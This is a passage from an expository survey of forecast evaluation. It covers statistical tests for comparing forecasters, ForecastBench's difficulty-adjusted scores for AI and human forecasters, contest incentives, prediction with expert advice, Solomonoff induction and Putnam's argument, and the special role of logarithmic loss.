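where the analyst chooses ρ in advance to make the range narrowest at a particular time. Even with the best choice for t = 340, the margin is 0.16, which is hopeless for detecting Clara's advantage of 0.01. Their main method uses the observed variability of the differences instead of the worst case, and is often much more precise. It needs no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, only that the losses are bounded. In their baseball data, it still took about 10,000 games to separate the Las Vegas odds from FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

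| Test | Question | What it assumes | Valid however often one looks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | Is the average difference in expected loss zero? | Stationary differences and a long record | No |
| Giacomini–White | Can information known in advance predict who will do better? | Forecasting methods with a fixed window of data, near-independence of distant events, and a long record | No |
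| Henzi and Ziegel | Is one forecaster at least as good as the other every time? | Nothing about how outcomes arise | Yes |
| Choe and Ramdas | How large is the average expected difference so far? | Bounded losses | Yes |

Because the tests evaluate different hypotheses, they can give different results on the same data. Henzi and Ziegel compared two statistical methods for forecasting rain at Brussels airport three days ahead. The average Brier losses were 0.134 and 0.136, and the Diebold–Mariano test found no significant difference (p = 0.19). But the e-value was above 100 against the hypothesis that the second method was always at least as good as the first. In most of Henzi and Ziegel's comparisons, the two approaches led to the same conclusion.

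### Forecasters who answer different questions

All four tests compare losses on the same questions. If forecasters choose their own questions, average losses can be badly misleading. A forecaster who gives the exact probability for events as uncertain as a coin toss has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Someone who says 0.8 for events with a probability of 0.95 has an expected loss of only 0.07, even though each forecast is 0.15 too low. *An IRT forecasting model* makes this criticism of average Brier losses and proposes estimating each person's expertise and each question's difficulty together, a method from educational testing.

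ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI systems and human forecasters, has to compare forecasters that answered different questions, because new systems keep arriving and old questions can't be asked again. Its yes-or-no questions are either market questions, taken from prediction platforms, or dataset questions, generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics. The organisers used to rank forecasters by their Brier losses but now adjust each loss for the question's difficulty, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

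For market questions, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, describes the calculation used on the main leaderboard. If the forecast is f and the market price on the day forecasts are due is m, the adjusted loss is

(f − y)² − (m − y)².

If the market says 0.3, a forecaster says 0.2 and the event doesn't happen, her adjusted loss is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. If the event does happen, her adjusted loss is 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. Since her forecast doesn't affect the market's loss, subtracting that loss leaves the rule proper, unlike the division in a skill score. A forecaster who copied the market price would score zero.

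Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench fits a model in which each loss is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and random noise. The model can compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions if other forecasters overlap with both. Suppose A has an average loss of 0.10 on one set of questions and B has an average loss of 0.20 on another. If a third forecaster, C, averaged 0.15 on A's set and 0.30 on B's, then A beat C by 0.05 and B beat C by 0.10. The model therefore ranks B above A, although B's average loss is twice as high.

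This is reasonable if A would have beaten C by the same amount on B's questions. If A's strengths lie elsewhere, the ranking may be wrong, and more questions of the same kinds won't correct it. Each link also adds sampling error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the AI model GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), who made their forecasts in July 2024. The comparison between them depended entirely on intermediate models.

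The adjustment still seems to be much better than none. In simulations that Dominus reports, the benchmark's organisers found a rank correlation of 0.91 between adjusted losses and true skill, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier losses. Dominus also checked whether the market's loss measures difficulty fairly. When the market's loss rises by one unit, the average forecaster's loss rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so forecasters with harder questions tend to look better than they are. But correcting for this moved the superforecasters' adjusted loss on market questions only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

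The leaderboard converts adjusted losses to a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier loss) × 100. The index is 50 for someone who always says 0.5 and 100 for a perfect forecaster. Before converting an adjusted loss, the organisers add back the average difficulty of all questions. For market questions in August 2026, that average was 0.0769, which gave the superforecasters an index of 75.6. Their index had fallen by 4.7 points in four months, even though their forecasts and adjusted loss had not changed, because newer questions had raised the average difficulty. Indexes from different dates are therefore not comparable.

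In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the difference between the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters. A high p-value is weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good, since a small or noisy sample would also produce one. The Institute judged the overlapping confidence intervals more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and warned that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline is fixed. The Institute evidently saw a need for fresh human forecasts too, since it planned a new round for the autumn.

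On a large leaderboard, some entries can also look better than they are by luck. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price. Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system were significantly better, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. But 90 entries might have been exactly as good as the market, and if so, about two of them would have looked significantly better by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry was demonstrably better than the market, and 442 were demonstrably worse. Dominus still reports the two uncorrected results because others had singled out those forecasters before the analysis.

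### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

We can test a forecaster without comparing her to others by checking whether the outcomes are plausible given her forecasts, but she can pass some such tests even if she knows nothing. For example, one test checks whether her actual Brier loss is close to the expected loss implied by her forecasts. If she always says 0.5, both losses are exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so she always passes.

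Calibration is a more serious test, but Foster and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass that too. Alvaro Sandroni's *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration. If a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of days, using only the forecasts and the outcomes, and someone who states the true probabilities passes with probability at least 0.95, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows nothing can also pass with probability at least 0.95 on every possible sequence of outcomes, by randomizing her forecasts in a suitable way.

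The proof uses the same minimax argument as Hart's proof for calibration, with the test as a game against an opponent called Nature. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could pass with probability at least 0.95 by announcing the correct probabilities, so she also has a single random strategy that does about equally well whatever Nature does. (In this game Nature has only finitely many sequences to choose from, which lets Sandroni apply a version of the theorem that allows the forecaster infinitely many options.)

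Making the test harder by requiring a Brier loss below 0.2 would fail a real expert whenever the events were as unpredictable as coin tosses. Comparing two forecasters avoids this problem, because an informed forecaster can show how predictable the events were.

Suppose an expert states the true probability, p, each day and a rival says q. Each outcome multiplies their likelihood ratio, which starts at 1, by the probability the rival gave to that outcome divided by the probability the expert gave to it. The expected multiplier is

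p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

so the ratio is like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 in the rival's favour is at most 1 in 20. This is true however cleverly the rival randomises, provided that she doesn't know the outcome in advance.

The likelihood ratio also tends to move in the expert's favour when the forecasts differ. If Clara's 0.7 is correct and Dan says 0.6, the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in her favour after about 140 questions on average, whereas the betting test of their Brier losses needed about 530. The likelihood ratio is faster because it only has to distinguish 0.7 from 0.6, while the betting test has to rule out every probability up to 0.65. But if neither forecaster knows the true probability, a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the favoured one has the lower expected Brier loss.

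Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that a test based on the likelihood ratio can identify the informed expert with any desired reliability, within a number of days fixed in advance, unless the two experts' forecasts were close on all but a limited number of days. In that case, neither expert is much better than the other. Ehud Kavaler and Rann Smorodinsky proved in *On Comparison of Experts* (2019) that, for an endless record, the likelihood ratio is essentially the only basis for a comparison that meets two natural requirements. Roughly, the test must never rank someone who states the true probabilities below a rival, and it must pick one expert over the other when one gave no chance to outcomes that the other thought possible.

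Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why the minimax argument no longer helps an ignorant forecaster. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain will be 0.9 or 0.1, and only the expert sees the result. For anyone else the chance of rain is 0.5, so a fair test of a single forecaster should pass her if she lacks the expert's information and says 0.5. But if she is compared with the expert, who says 0.9 or 0.1, the likelihood ratio typically favours him by more than 20 to 1 within about ten days. If there is no informed rival, a comparison shows only which forecaster did better, and both may be ignorant.

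### Contests

Proper scoring rules reward honesty when forecasters want to minimise their expected loss. But in a contest with a single prize for the lowest loss, forecasters want to maximise their chance of coming first. Suppose a hundred people agree that each of twenty independent events has a probability of 0.9. If everyone says 0.9, they all tie, and each has a 1 per cent chance of the prize. If one of them instead says 1 every time, her expected total Brier loss rises from 1.8 to 2.0, but she has a 12 per cent chance of winning outright with a perfect score, because that is the chance that all twenty events happen.

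*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* makes the same criticism of counting how often a forecaster finishes in the top ten. Overconfidence hurts her score in the long run, but over a short run it can amplify good luck. A forecaster who is behind may also do best to bet against an event that all the leaders confidently expect, even if she agrees with them, because copying them would leave her behind whatever happened.

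The prize has this effect because it isn't a linear function of the loss. The Brier Index has the same flaw. Kučinskas and colleagues first described it as strictly proper, then corrected themselves after readers pointed out that for a single question it is the absolute error on a reversed scale, which is improper. With ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one, because the average loss is more predictable. Adding questions helps less in contests. If the leading contestants are nearly equal in skill, their differences in expected loss can be small compared with luck even after hundreds of questions, so a gamble may still improve someone's chance of winning.

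Organisers can instead make rewards change gradually with performance. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the human entrants in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. Coming first by a narrow margin then earns only slightly more than coming second. This scheme is still not exactly proper, because a forecaster's share also depends on the total number of points, which their own score affects.

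A single prize can be made compatible with honesty if a lottery decides who gets it. Jens Witkowski and colleagues studied such schemes in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). With n contestants and Brier losses averaged over all questions, each contestant can have a chance of winning equal to

(1 + the rivals' average loss − her own loss)/n.

The contestants' chances of winning are never negative and always add up to 1. Each contestant's chance falls linearly as her own loss rises, and she can't influence her rivals' losses, so an honest forecast gives her the best chance of winning. The disadvantage is that greater skill raises that chance only slightly. In a field of a hundred, a forecaster whose average loss is 0.1 lower than her rivals' has a 1.1 per cent chance of winning, compared with 1 per cent for an average contestant.

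## Predicting sequences without a known source

The comparisons so far have mostly relied on expected losses, which exist only if outcomes have probabilities. For a share price or an opponent's moves in a game, we may not know what the probabilities are, or whether there are any. We can still look for a predictor that never does much worse than the predictors we compare it with, on any sequence of outcomes.

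*Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1998) describes the problem as a game. Each day several experts announce forecasts, a learner hears them and announces her own, and then everyone sees the outcome. An expert can be any rule for making forecasts, even one that copies the others or always forecasts 0.3. The learner's regret is her total loss minus the lowest total loss of any expert. She wants a limit on her regret that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes.

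There is no similar limit on the forecaster's loss. An opponent who controls the weather can always choose an outcome to which she gave a probability of half or less, giving her a Brier loss of at least 1/4 every day. But the experts have to predict the same weather, and if they all predict it badly too, her regret stays small.

### Mixing experts under logarithmic loss

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's total loss depends only on the probability she gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. If she gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three outcomes that occurred, she gave the sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Her total loss is −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02, which is the sum of the three daily losses.

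Suppose the learner gives each expert i a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1, and gives every sequence the weighted average of the experts' probabilities for it. If expert i gave probability Pᵢ to what actually happened, the learner gave it at least wᵢPᵢ, because the other terms in the average can't be negative. Therefore

learner's total loss ≤ −ln(wᵢPᵢ) = (expert i's total loss) + ln(1/wᵢ).

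With eight equally weighted experts, her regret is at most ln 8 ≈ 2.08, however long the game lasts. Over a thousand days, that is at most about 0.002 a day on average. The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also gives this proof.

The learner can use this method one day at a time, without considering whole sequences. Each day she forecasts the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. After seeing the outcome, she updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Suppose one expert always gives rain a probability of 0.8, another always gives it 0.3, and they start with equal weights. The learner's first forecast is 0.55. If it rains, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and her next forecast is 0.66.

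Large classes of experts add little to regret. A thousand equally weighted experts raise the limit on regret to 6.9, and a million raise it to 13.8. Even an infinite class can be manageable. Haussler and colleagues describe how Jorma Rissanen handled statistical models with k adjustable numbers. Over n days, it is enough to try values of each number spaced about 1/√n apart, which gives about n^(k/2) experts and a regret of about (k/2) ln n. A learner competing with every constant forecast at once has k = 1, so her regret is about 3.5 after a thousand days.

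### Mixable losses

The proof works because e raised to minus the logarithmic loss is a probability, and probabilities can be averaged. Some other losses are similar enough for the same idea to work. A loss ℓ is η-mixable, for a positive number η, if for any experts' forecasts fᵢ and any weights wᵢ there is a single forecast f such that

e^(−ηℓ(f, y)) ≥ Σ wᵢ e^(−ηℓ(fᵢ, y)) for both y = 0 and y = 1.

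A loss is mixable if this inequality holds for some η. The logarithmic loss is mixable with η = 1, because predicting the weighted average of the forecasts makes the two sides equal. The Brier loss is mixable with η = 2.

For mixable losses, the learner can use the aggregating algorithm, which Vladimir Vovk introduced in 1990. Each day has three steps:

1. For each outcome y, she calculates a target loss, g(y) = −(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ e^(−ηℓ(fᵢ, y)).
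2. She announces a forecast whose loss will be at most g(0) if y = 0 and at most g(1) if y = 1. Mixability guarantees that there is one.
3. When she knows the outcome, she multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓ(fᵢ, y)) and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose two equally weighted experts give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and forecasts are scored by Brier loss. The target losses are 0.289 if the event doesn't happen and 0.232 if it does. A forecast of 0.53 meets both targets, with losses of 0.281 and 0.221. The plain average, 0.55, misses the first target because its loss is 0.303 if the event doesn't happen.

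The daily targets add up as logarithmic losses do. If expert i has first-day weight wᵢ and total loss Lᵢ, the targets total −(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ e^(−ηLᵢ), which is at most Lᵢ + (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ) for every i. With eight equally weighted experts and the Brier loss, the regret is at most (ln 8)/2 ≈ 1.04. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, add that no method can guarantee a regret of (ln N)/η against N experts if the loss is not η-mixable.

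Absolute error is not mixable. Suppose two equally weighted experts predict 0 and 1. The target loss under either outcome is −(1/η) ln((1 + e^(−η))/2), which is below 1/2 for every positive η. But any forecast's absolute errors under the two outcomes add to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more and exceeds the target.

If a fair coin decides the outcomes, every learner expects to lose 1/2 per toss, but the luckier of these two experts will probably lose less. After 10,000 tosses, that expert's total loss is on average about 40 lower than the learner's, and the gap grows with the square root of the number of tosses. According to Haussler and colleagues, the best possible limit on regret for absolute error grows at the same rate. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) confirms, in a more general setting, that a constant limit on regret is possible only for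 mixable losses.

For proper rules, mixability depends on how the rule weights users with different thresholds. Let w(θ) be the weight a rule gives to threshold θ. The ratio of this weight to the logarithmic rule's is θ(1 − θ)w(θ). In *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, Vovk (2015) proves that a smooth proper rule is mixable exactly when this ratio has an upper limit, and that the largest possible η is 1 divided by that limit. The Brier loss has a ratio of 2θ(1 − θ), with a maximum of 1/2, so η is 2. The spherical rule's ratio has a maximum of 0.71, so η is 1.41.

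The threshold loss of a single user is not mixable. If two experts' forecasts fall on opposite sides of the fruit grower's threshold, any compromise between them still leads him either to heat or not to heat. A learner with small regret under the Brier loss may therefore have large regret under a particular user's threshold loss.

### Experts who are judged by different losses

Chernov and Vovk consider experts who may use different losses to judge themselves and the learner. Each loss must be proper and mixable. The learner can still ensure that her total loss, measured by each expert's loss, exceeds that expert's total by at most (ln N)/η, where η belongs to that expert's loss. Suppose four of eight experts use the Brier loss and the other four use the logarithmic loss. Her total Brier loss will exceed any of the first four experts' by at most 1.04, and her total logarithmic loss will exceed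 any of the others' by at most 2.08. These are the same limits as when everyone uses a single loss.

The method is called defensive forecasting, and it depends on an inequality that holds for every proper, η-mixable loss. If the learner says p and an expert says g, then

p · e^(η[ℓ(p, 1) − ℓ(g, 1)]) + (1 − p) · e^(η[ℓ(p, 0) − ℓ(g, 0)]) ≤ 1.

The learner keeps a score for each expert, starting at 1. Each day she multiplies it by e^(η × (her loss − the expert's loss)). Each expert has its own η and its own loss function, which is used to measure both losses. A high score means she has done worse than the expert by that expert's loss function. The inequality implies that if the chance of rain were p, announcing p would not raise the average score in expectation.

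She now looks for a forecast p at which rain and dry weather would change the average score by the same amount. That amount is then also the expected change, so it can't be positive. If there is no such p, a forecast of 0 or 1 keeps the average from rising whether or not it rains. The average score therefore never exceeds 1, so no single score exceeds N and no expert is ahead of her by more than (ln N)/η. The losses have to be proper because she must use the same forecast p under all of them.

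*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) traces defensive forecasting to Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer in 2005, and also uses it to achieve calibration. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues found in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2010) that when all the experts are scored by the same loss function, defensive forecasting gives the same guarantees and forecasts as the aggregating algorithm.

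A cautious learner may want to match every expert under every loss. Chernov and Vovk achieve this by treating each pair of an expert and a loss as a separate expert. With N experts and M losses, the limit becomes (ln MN)/η. If there are eight experts and the only losses are Brier and logarithmic, the limits are 1.39 and 2.77 respectively. With a hundred losses, the limit for the Brier loss would rise only to 3.34. But the guarantee covers only a finite list of mixable losses, so it doesn't include the threshold losses of individual users.

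The method also allows experts to abstain. For example, a specialist in snow may forecast only in winter. On the days when the specialist forecasts, the learner does nearly as well.

### Mixing every computable source

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a much larger mixture, which includes every pattern that a computer program could generate. Sterkenburg presents the simplest version as a mixture over all computable sources, meaning all probability distributions over sequences that some program can calculate. There are infinitely many, but each has a program that is a finite text, so we can number them and give each a positive weight. A popular choice is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the source's shortest program. (The programming language must be one in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to at most 1.)

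The earlier proof still applies. On any sequence, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the corresponding source. With the weights just described, this bound is about 0.69 per bit of the predictor's program. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program can have a total loss at most about 693 lower than the mixture's, however long the sequence is.

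If the outcomes come from one of these sources, the mixture learns that source's probabilities. For yes-or-no outcomes, a bound in Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* implies that the squared differences between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities have an expected total of at most ½ ln(1/w) over the infinite sequence, where w is the weight the mixture gives the true source. For a source with a 100-bit program, this limit is about 35, so the expected number of days on which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

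Sterkenburg distinguishes two claims about such a predictor. The first is that it is reliable because it converges to the truth whenever the source is computable. This assumes that nature is computable, but Mark Schervish remarked that nature may not have the same limitations as statisticians. The second is that the predictor is optimal because it does nearly as well as any computable predictor on every sequence. This assumes only that our own prediction methods are computable, which is much easier to defend.

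Hutter also proves that the mixture is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well under every source in the class and better under at least one. This is a weak kind of optimality because it doesn't determine the weights, which can matter a great deal. Suppose it has rained every day for a million days. One source gives probability 1 to rain every day forever, and another gives probability 1 to rain for exactly a million days and dry weather after that. Both gave probability 1 to everything so far, so the evidence hasn't changed their relative weights. If the first source started with a hundred times the weight of the second, the odds between these two are still 100 to 1 for rain tomorrow, and swapping the starting weights would make them 100 to 1 for dry weather.

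Hutter argues for the weights 2^(−K), which favour simple sources. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program in one language can run in another if we add a translator, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. Sterkenburg points out that this difference can be as large as we like if we choose the second language after seeing the sequence. He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The guarantee comes from giving every source some weight, and any other positive weights would provide one too.

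### Putnam's argument

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concludes that, "ignoring computational issues", the problem of sequence prediction has been solved universally. But no program can carry out the whole calculation, for a reason the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already published in 1963. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) describes Putnam's argument as an attack on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal learning machine.

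Any computable predictor, F, can be used to build a sequence one outcome at a time. At each step, F forecasts the next outcome from the outcomes so far. If the forecast is above 0.5, the next outcome is set to 0, and otherwise it is set to 1.

F loses at least 1/4 under the Brier loss at every step, and at least ln 2 (about 0.69) under the logarithmic loss. But the instructions for building the sequence are a program, so another computable predictor can follow them, forecast every outcome with certainty and lose nothing. After a thousand steps, F's total Brier loss is at least 250 more than that predictor's.

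For example, let F be Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) of happening the next day if it has happened on k of the n days so far. The rule is itself an equally weighted mixture of all constant probabilities.

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
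| 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.33 |

The sequence alternates, which is easy to notice. We could improve F by adding a test for alternation, but a different sequence would defeat the new predictor.

Randomising protected the forecaster from this kind of opponent when the goal was calibration, but it doesn't help here. Her expected Brier loss is never below the loss of her average forecast. So if a program can calculate that average each day, the opponent can pick the outcome farther from it, and her expected loss will still be at least 1/4 a day.

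No computable predictor can do nearly as well as every computable predictor on every sequence. The universal mixture does, so it can't be computable.

Putnam demanded that a good method eventually detect any computable pattern, including a law that makes every prime-numbered object red. According to Sterkenburg, Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that it was enough to consider laws of "finite span", in which the next outcome depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. This weaker demand can be met, because we can list such laws by program and calculate a mixture of them to any accuracy. However, the mixture is not guaranteed to predict other patterns well.

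Putnam thought scientists escape the argument because they keep proposing new theories. At any time, they can use the first theory on the list that fits all the data so far, and if someone ever proposes the true theory, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this is no advantage over a mixture. If a program proposes the theories, Putnam's construction defeats it too, and if they come from somewhere else, a mixture could take them from the same place.

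Leonid Levin's version of Solomonoff's theory weakens the computability requirement instead. We can't compute a list of all computable sources, because no program can reliably identify the programs that stop producing output. Levin keeps such programs in the mixture, so its probabilities for the next outcome can add up to less than 1. This allows the mixture to belong to the class it covers. We can also approximate the probability it gives to any finite sequence by running more programs for longer, which never lowers the estimate.

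But a forecast is one of these probabilities divided by another, and the ratio may move up or down as the estimates improve. Sterkenburg shows that we can't approximate the forecasts steadily from below. If we could, we could add 1s to the sequence until we could confirm that the forecast of another 1 was above 0.5, then add a 0, and repeat forever. The result would be a computable sequence on which the predictor kept being wrong, although it is supposed to learn every computable sequence.

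Others suggest using a computable approximation. The usual defence of the arbitrary choice of language is that different choices lead to the same forecasts in the long run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that using approximations conflicts with this defence, because Putnam's construction defeats every computable approximation, so they aren't guaranteed to converge. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal mixture for some choice of language, so advice to approximate it gives very little guidance.

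A more practical reply to Putnam's argument is that sequences in nature are not designed to defeat a particular program. The sequence that defeats F is tailored to F, and generating it takes slightly more work than running F. A learner who wants to compete only with predictors that run within a fixed time limit can mix them computably, although she may need more time than any of them. Putnam's argument rules out a usable predictor that can compete with every computable rival, but not one that can compete with a more modest class, which someone has to choose.

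### What is special about logarithmic loss

Mixtures have their simplest guarantee under the logarithmic loss, and Vovk gives another reason to prefer this loss. He calls a predictor optimal for a sequence if its total loss never exceeds a benchmark by more than some constant. The benchmark is roughly the loss of the best method with unlimited computing time. He proves that a predictor that is optimal for a sequence under the logarithmic loss is also optimal for it under every computable proper mixable loss.

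The proof uses the same inequality as defensive forecasting. Suppose a predictor says p and a rival who says g is beating it under some other loss, ℓ. We can build a new rival who gives the two outcomes these probabilities:

p · e^(η[ℓ(p, 1) − ℓ(g, 1)]) for the event and (1 − p) · e^(η[ℓ(p, 0) − ℓ(g, 0)]) for no event.

By the inequality, the new rival's probabilities add up to at most 1. Whatever happens, the new rival's logarithmic loss is lower than the predictor's by η times the old rival's advantage under ℓ. For example, take the Brier loss with η = 2. If the predictor says 0.5, the old rival says 0.1 and the event doesn't happen, the old rival's Brier loss is 0.24 lower than the predictor's, and the new rival's logarithmic loss is 0.48 lower. A predictor that falls further and further behind under ℓ therefore also falls further and further behind under the logarithmic loss.

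The converse is false. Suppose it never rains and a forecaster uses Laplace's rule. On day t she gives rain a probability of 1/(t + 1). Her daily Brier loss is 1/(t + 1)², which adds up to 0.64 over an infinite number of days. Her daily logarithmic loss is ln((t + 1)/t), which adds up to ln(T + 1) after T days. This total is 6.9 after a thousand days and 13.8 after a million, and it grows without limit. A predictor that always gives rain a probability of 0 has no loss under either measure. Laplace's rule is therefore optimal for this sequence under the Brier loss but not under the logarithmic loss. It is also optimal under the spherical loss, whose total is finite too. With Vovk's slightly larger forecasts, the logarithmic loss grows almost as fast as √T.

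The difference comes from users with thresholds close to 0 or 1. The ratio of the Brier loss's weight to the logarithmic loss's weight, 2θ(1 − θ), falls to zero at both ends, so the Brier loss differs little between a forecaster who approaches certainty quickly and one who approaches it slowly. Vovk proves that a smooth proper mixable loss is as demanding as the logarithmic loss exactly when the corresponding ratio for that loss stays above some positive number. *The Geometry of Mixability* (2023) interprets this condition as a comparison with the logarithmic loss near 0 and 1.

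If forecasts must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, as many experimenters require, the same predictors are optimal under the logarithmic loss and the Brier loss. But a predictor's excess over the benchmark may still be about 50 times as large under the logarithmic loss as under the Brier loss.

Vovk concludes that experimenters should prefer the logarithmic loss because it is the most selective. He acknowledges that many avoid it because good algorithms often have an infinite average loss on large test sets. His theorem also implies little about a record of ordinary length, since it allows any constant excess, however large.

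Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove a result that applies to each forecast separately. Take any smooth, strictly proper loss that is convex in the forecast and charges nothing for a certain forecast that proves right. Its divergence is at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra expected loss under the logarithmic rule. The constant depends on the loss but not on the forecast or the truth. For the Brier loss, the result is

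(p − q)² ≤ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Hutter uses a version that is twice as strong, with 2(p − q)² on the left.

The stronger version also protects users with a single threshold, whose losses are not smooth. When the true probability is p, a forecast of q misleads only users whose thresholds lie between p and q, and it raises their expected loss by at most |p − q|. So if a predictor's average excess under the logarithmic loss is d, no user's average excess is more than √(d/2). For example, if d is 0.02, no user loses more than an extra 0.1 per decision on average by following the forecasts instead of the true probabilities.

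Painsky and Wornell tested the idea on 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. The original forecasts had an infinite logarithmic loss because it sometimes rained after a forecast of zero probability. They fitted a simple correction to January forecasts by minimising the logarithmic loss, then applied it to the April forecasts.

| | Original forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
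|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | infinite | 0.234 |
| Brier loss | 0.0676 | 0.0675 |
| Share of wrong calls, counting 0.35 or more as "rain" | 0.0898 | 0.0901 |

The correction removed the infinite loss and hardly changed the other two measures. The share of wrong calls rose slightly, but this measure isn't proper, since it counts misses and false alarms as equally bad even though the threshold for calling rain is 0.35. The small rise is therefore weak evidence that the correction harmed anyone.

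Neither theorem justifies ranking two imperfect predictors for every user by their logarithmic loss. Vovk's theorem concerns predictors that stay within a constant of the benchmark, and doesn't compare two that both fall steadily behind it. Painsky and Wornell's inequality ensures that a small logarithmic excess keeps the excess under other losses small, but that excess can also be small when the logarithmic excess is large. When the truth is 0.1, for example, a forecast of 0.25 has half the logarithmic excess of a forecast of 0.01, but nearly three times the Brier excess. Minimising the logarithmic loss is a sensible way to protect unknown users, but the predictor with the lower logarithmic loss may still be worse for many of them.

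### Jeffreys's law

Two predictors can both be calibrated and still disagree on every forecast. But if both do well by a stricter standard than calibration, their forecasts must become similar. Dawid and Vovk (2009), in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, call this Jeffreys's law and prove several versions of it.

For the Brier loss, the proof needs only a third forecaster, a sceptic, who announces the average of the two forecasts. Averaging two forecasts, f and g, saves (f − g)²/4 in Brier loss each day, so over any number of days,

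(average of the two total losses) − (sceptic's total loss) = ¼ Σ (f − g)².

Suppose the two forecasts differ by 0.2 every day. After a thousand days, whatever the outcomes, the sceptic's total loss is 10 below the average of theirs, so the sceptic leads at least one of them by at least 10. If the squared differences add up to infinity, the sceptic's lead over at least one of them has no limit. So if no rival can get far ahead of either predictor, the differences between their forecasts must shrink to zero.

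The sceptic might still be far ahead of the first predictor on some days and far ahead of the second on others, without keeping either lead. Dawid and Vovk prevent this with the aggregating algorithm. They add imaginary experts who follow the sceptic's original forecasts until these are ahead of one of the predictors by 2^k, and then copy that predictor forever, which preserves the lead. The experts for each k have a weight of 2^(−k−1), so the sceptic's extra loss relative to them grows only linearly with k. Under the Brier loss, the sceptic loses less than 4 more than the experts who preserve a lead of 1,024. The sceptic's lead over at least one of the predictors therefore grows without limit and never disappears.

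This strong form of the law fails for absolute error. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcomes, one predictor always forecasts 0 and the other always forecasts 1. They never agree, but every forecast has an expected absolute error of 1/2, so the sceptic's lead over either of them behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game and need not grow. Dawid and Vovk prove only a weaker form for absolute error, in which the sceptic may lose the lead and regain it.

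*Logic of subjective probability* (2023) gives a version in terms of betting. A sceptic starts with one unit of money against each forecaster and bets at the odds that forecaster announces. If the forecasts are p and q, let

H = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)),

which is 1 if they agree and less than 1 otherwise. There is a strategy that multiplies the product of the sceptic's two fortunes by exactly 1/H² each day, whatever happens. It bets as if the true probability of each outcome were the geometric mean of the two forecasts for it, divided by H. If one forecaster says 0.9 every day and the other says 0.1, H is 0.6, and after six days at least one of the fortunes has grown more than twentyfold. If they say 0.7 and 0.6, as Clara and Dan did, this takes 542 days. A forecaster who states the true probabilities has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever losing to a sceptic on that scale, so the bets are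 evidence against at least one of the two. They can be made without knowing which forecaster is right, or whether either is.

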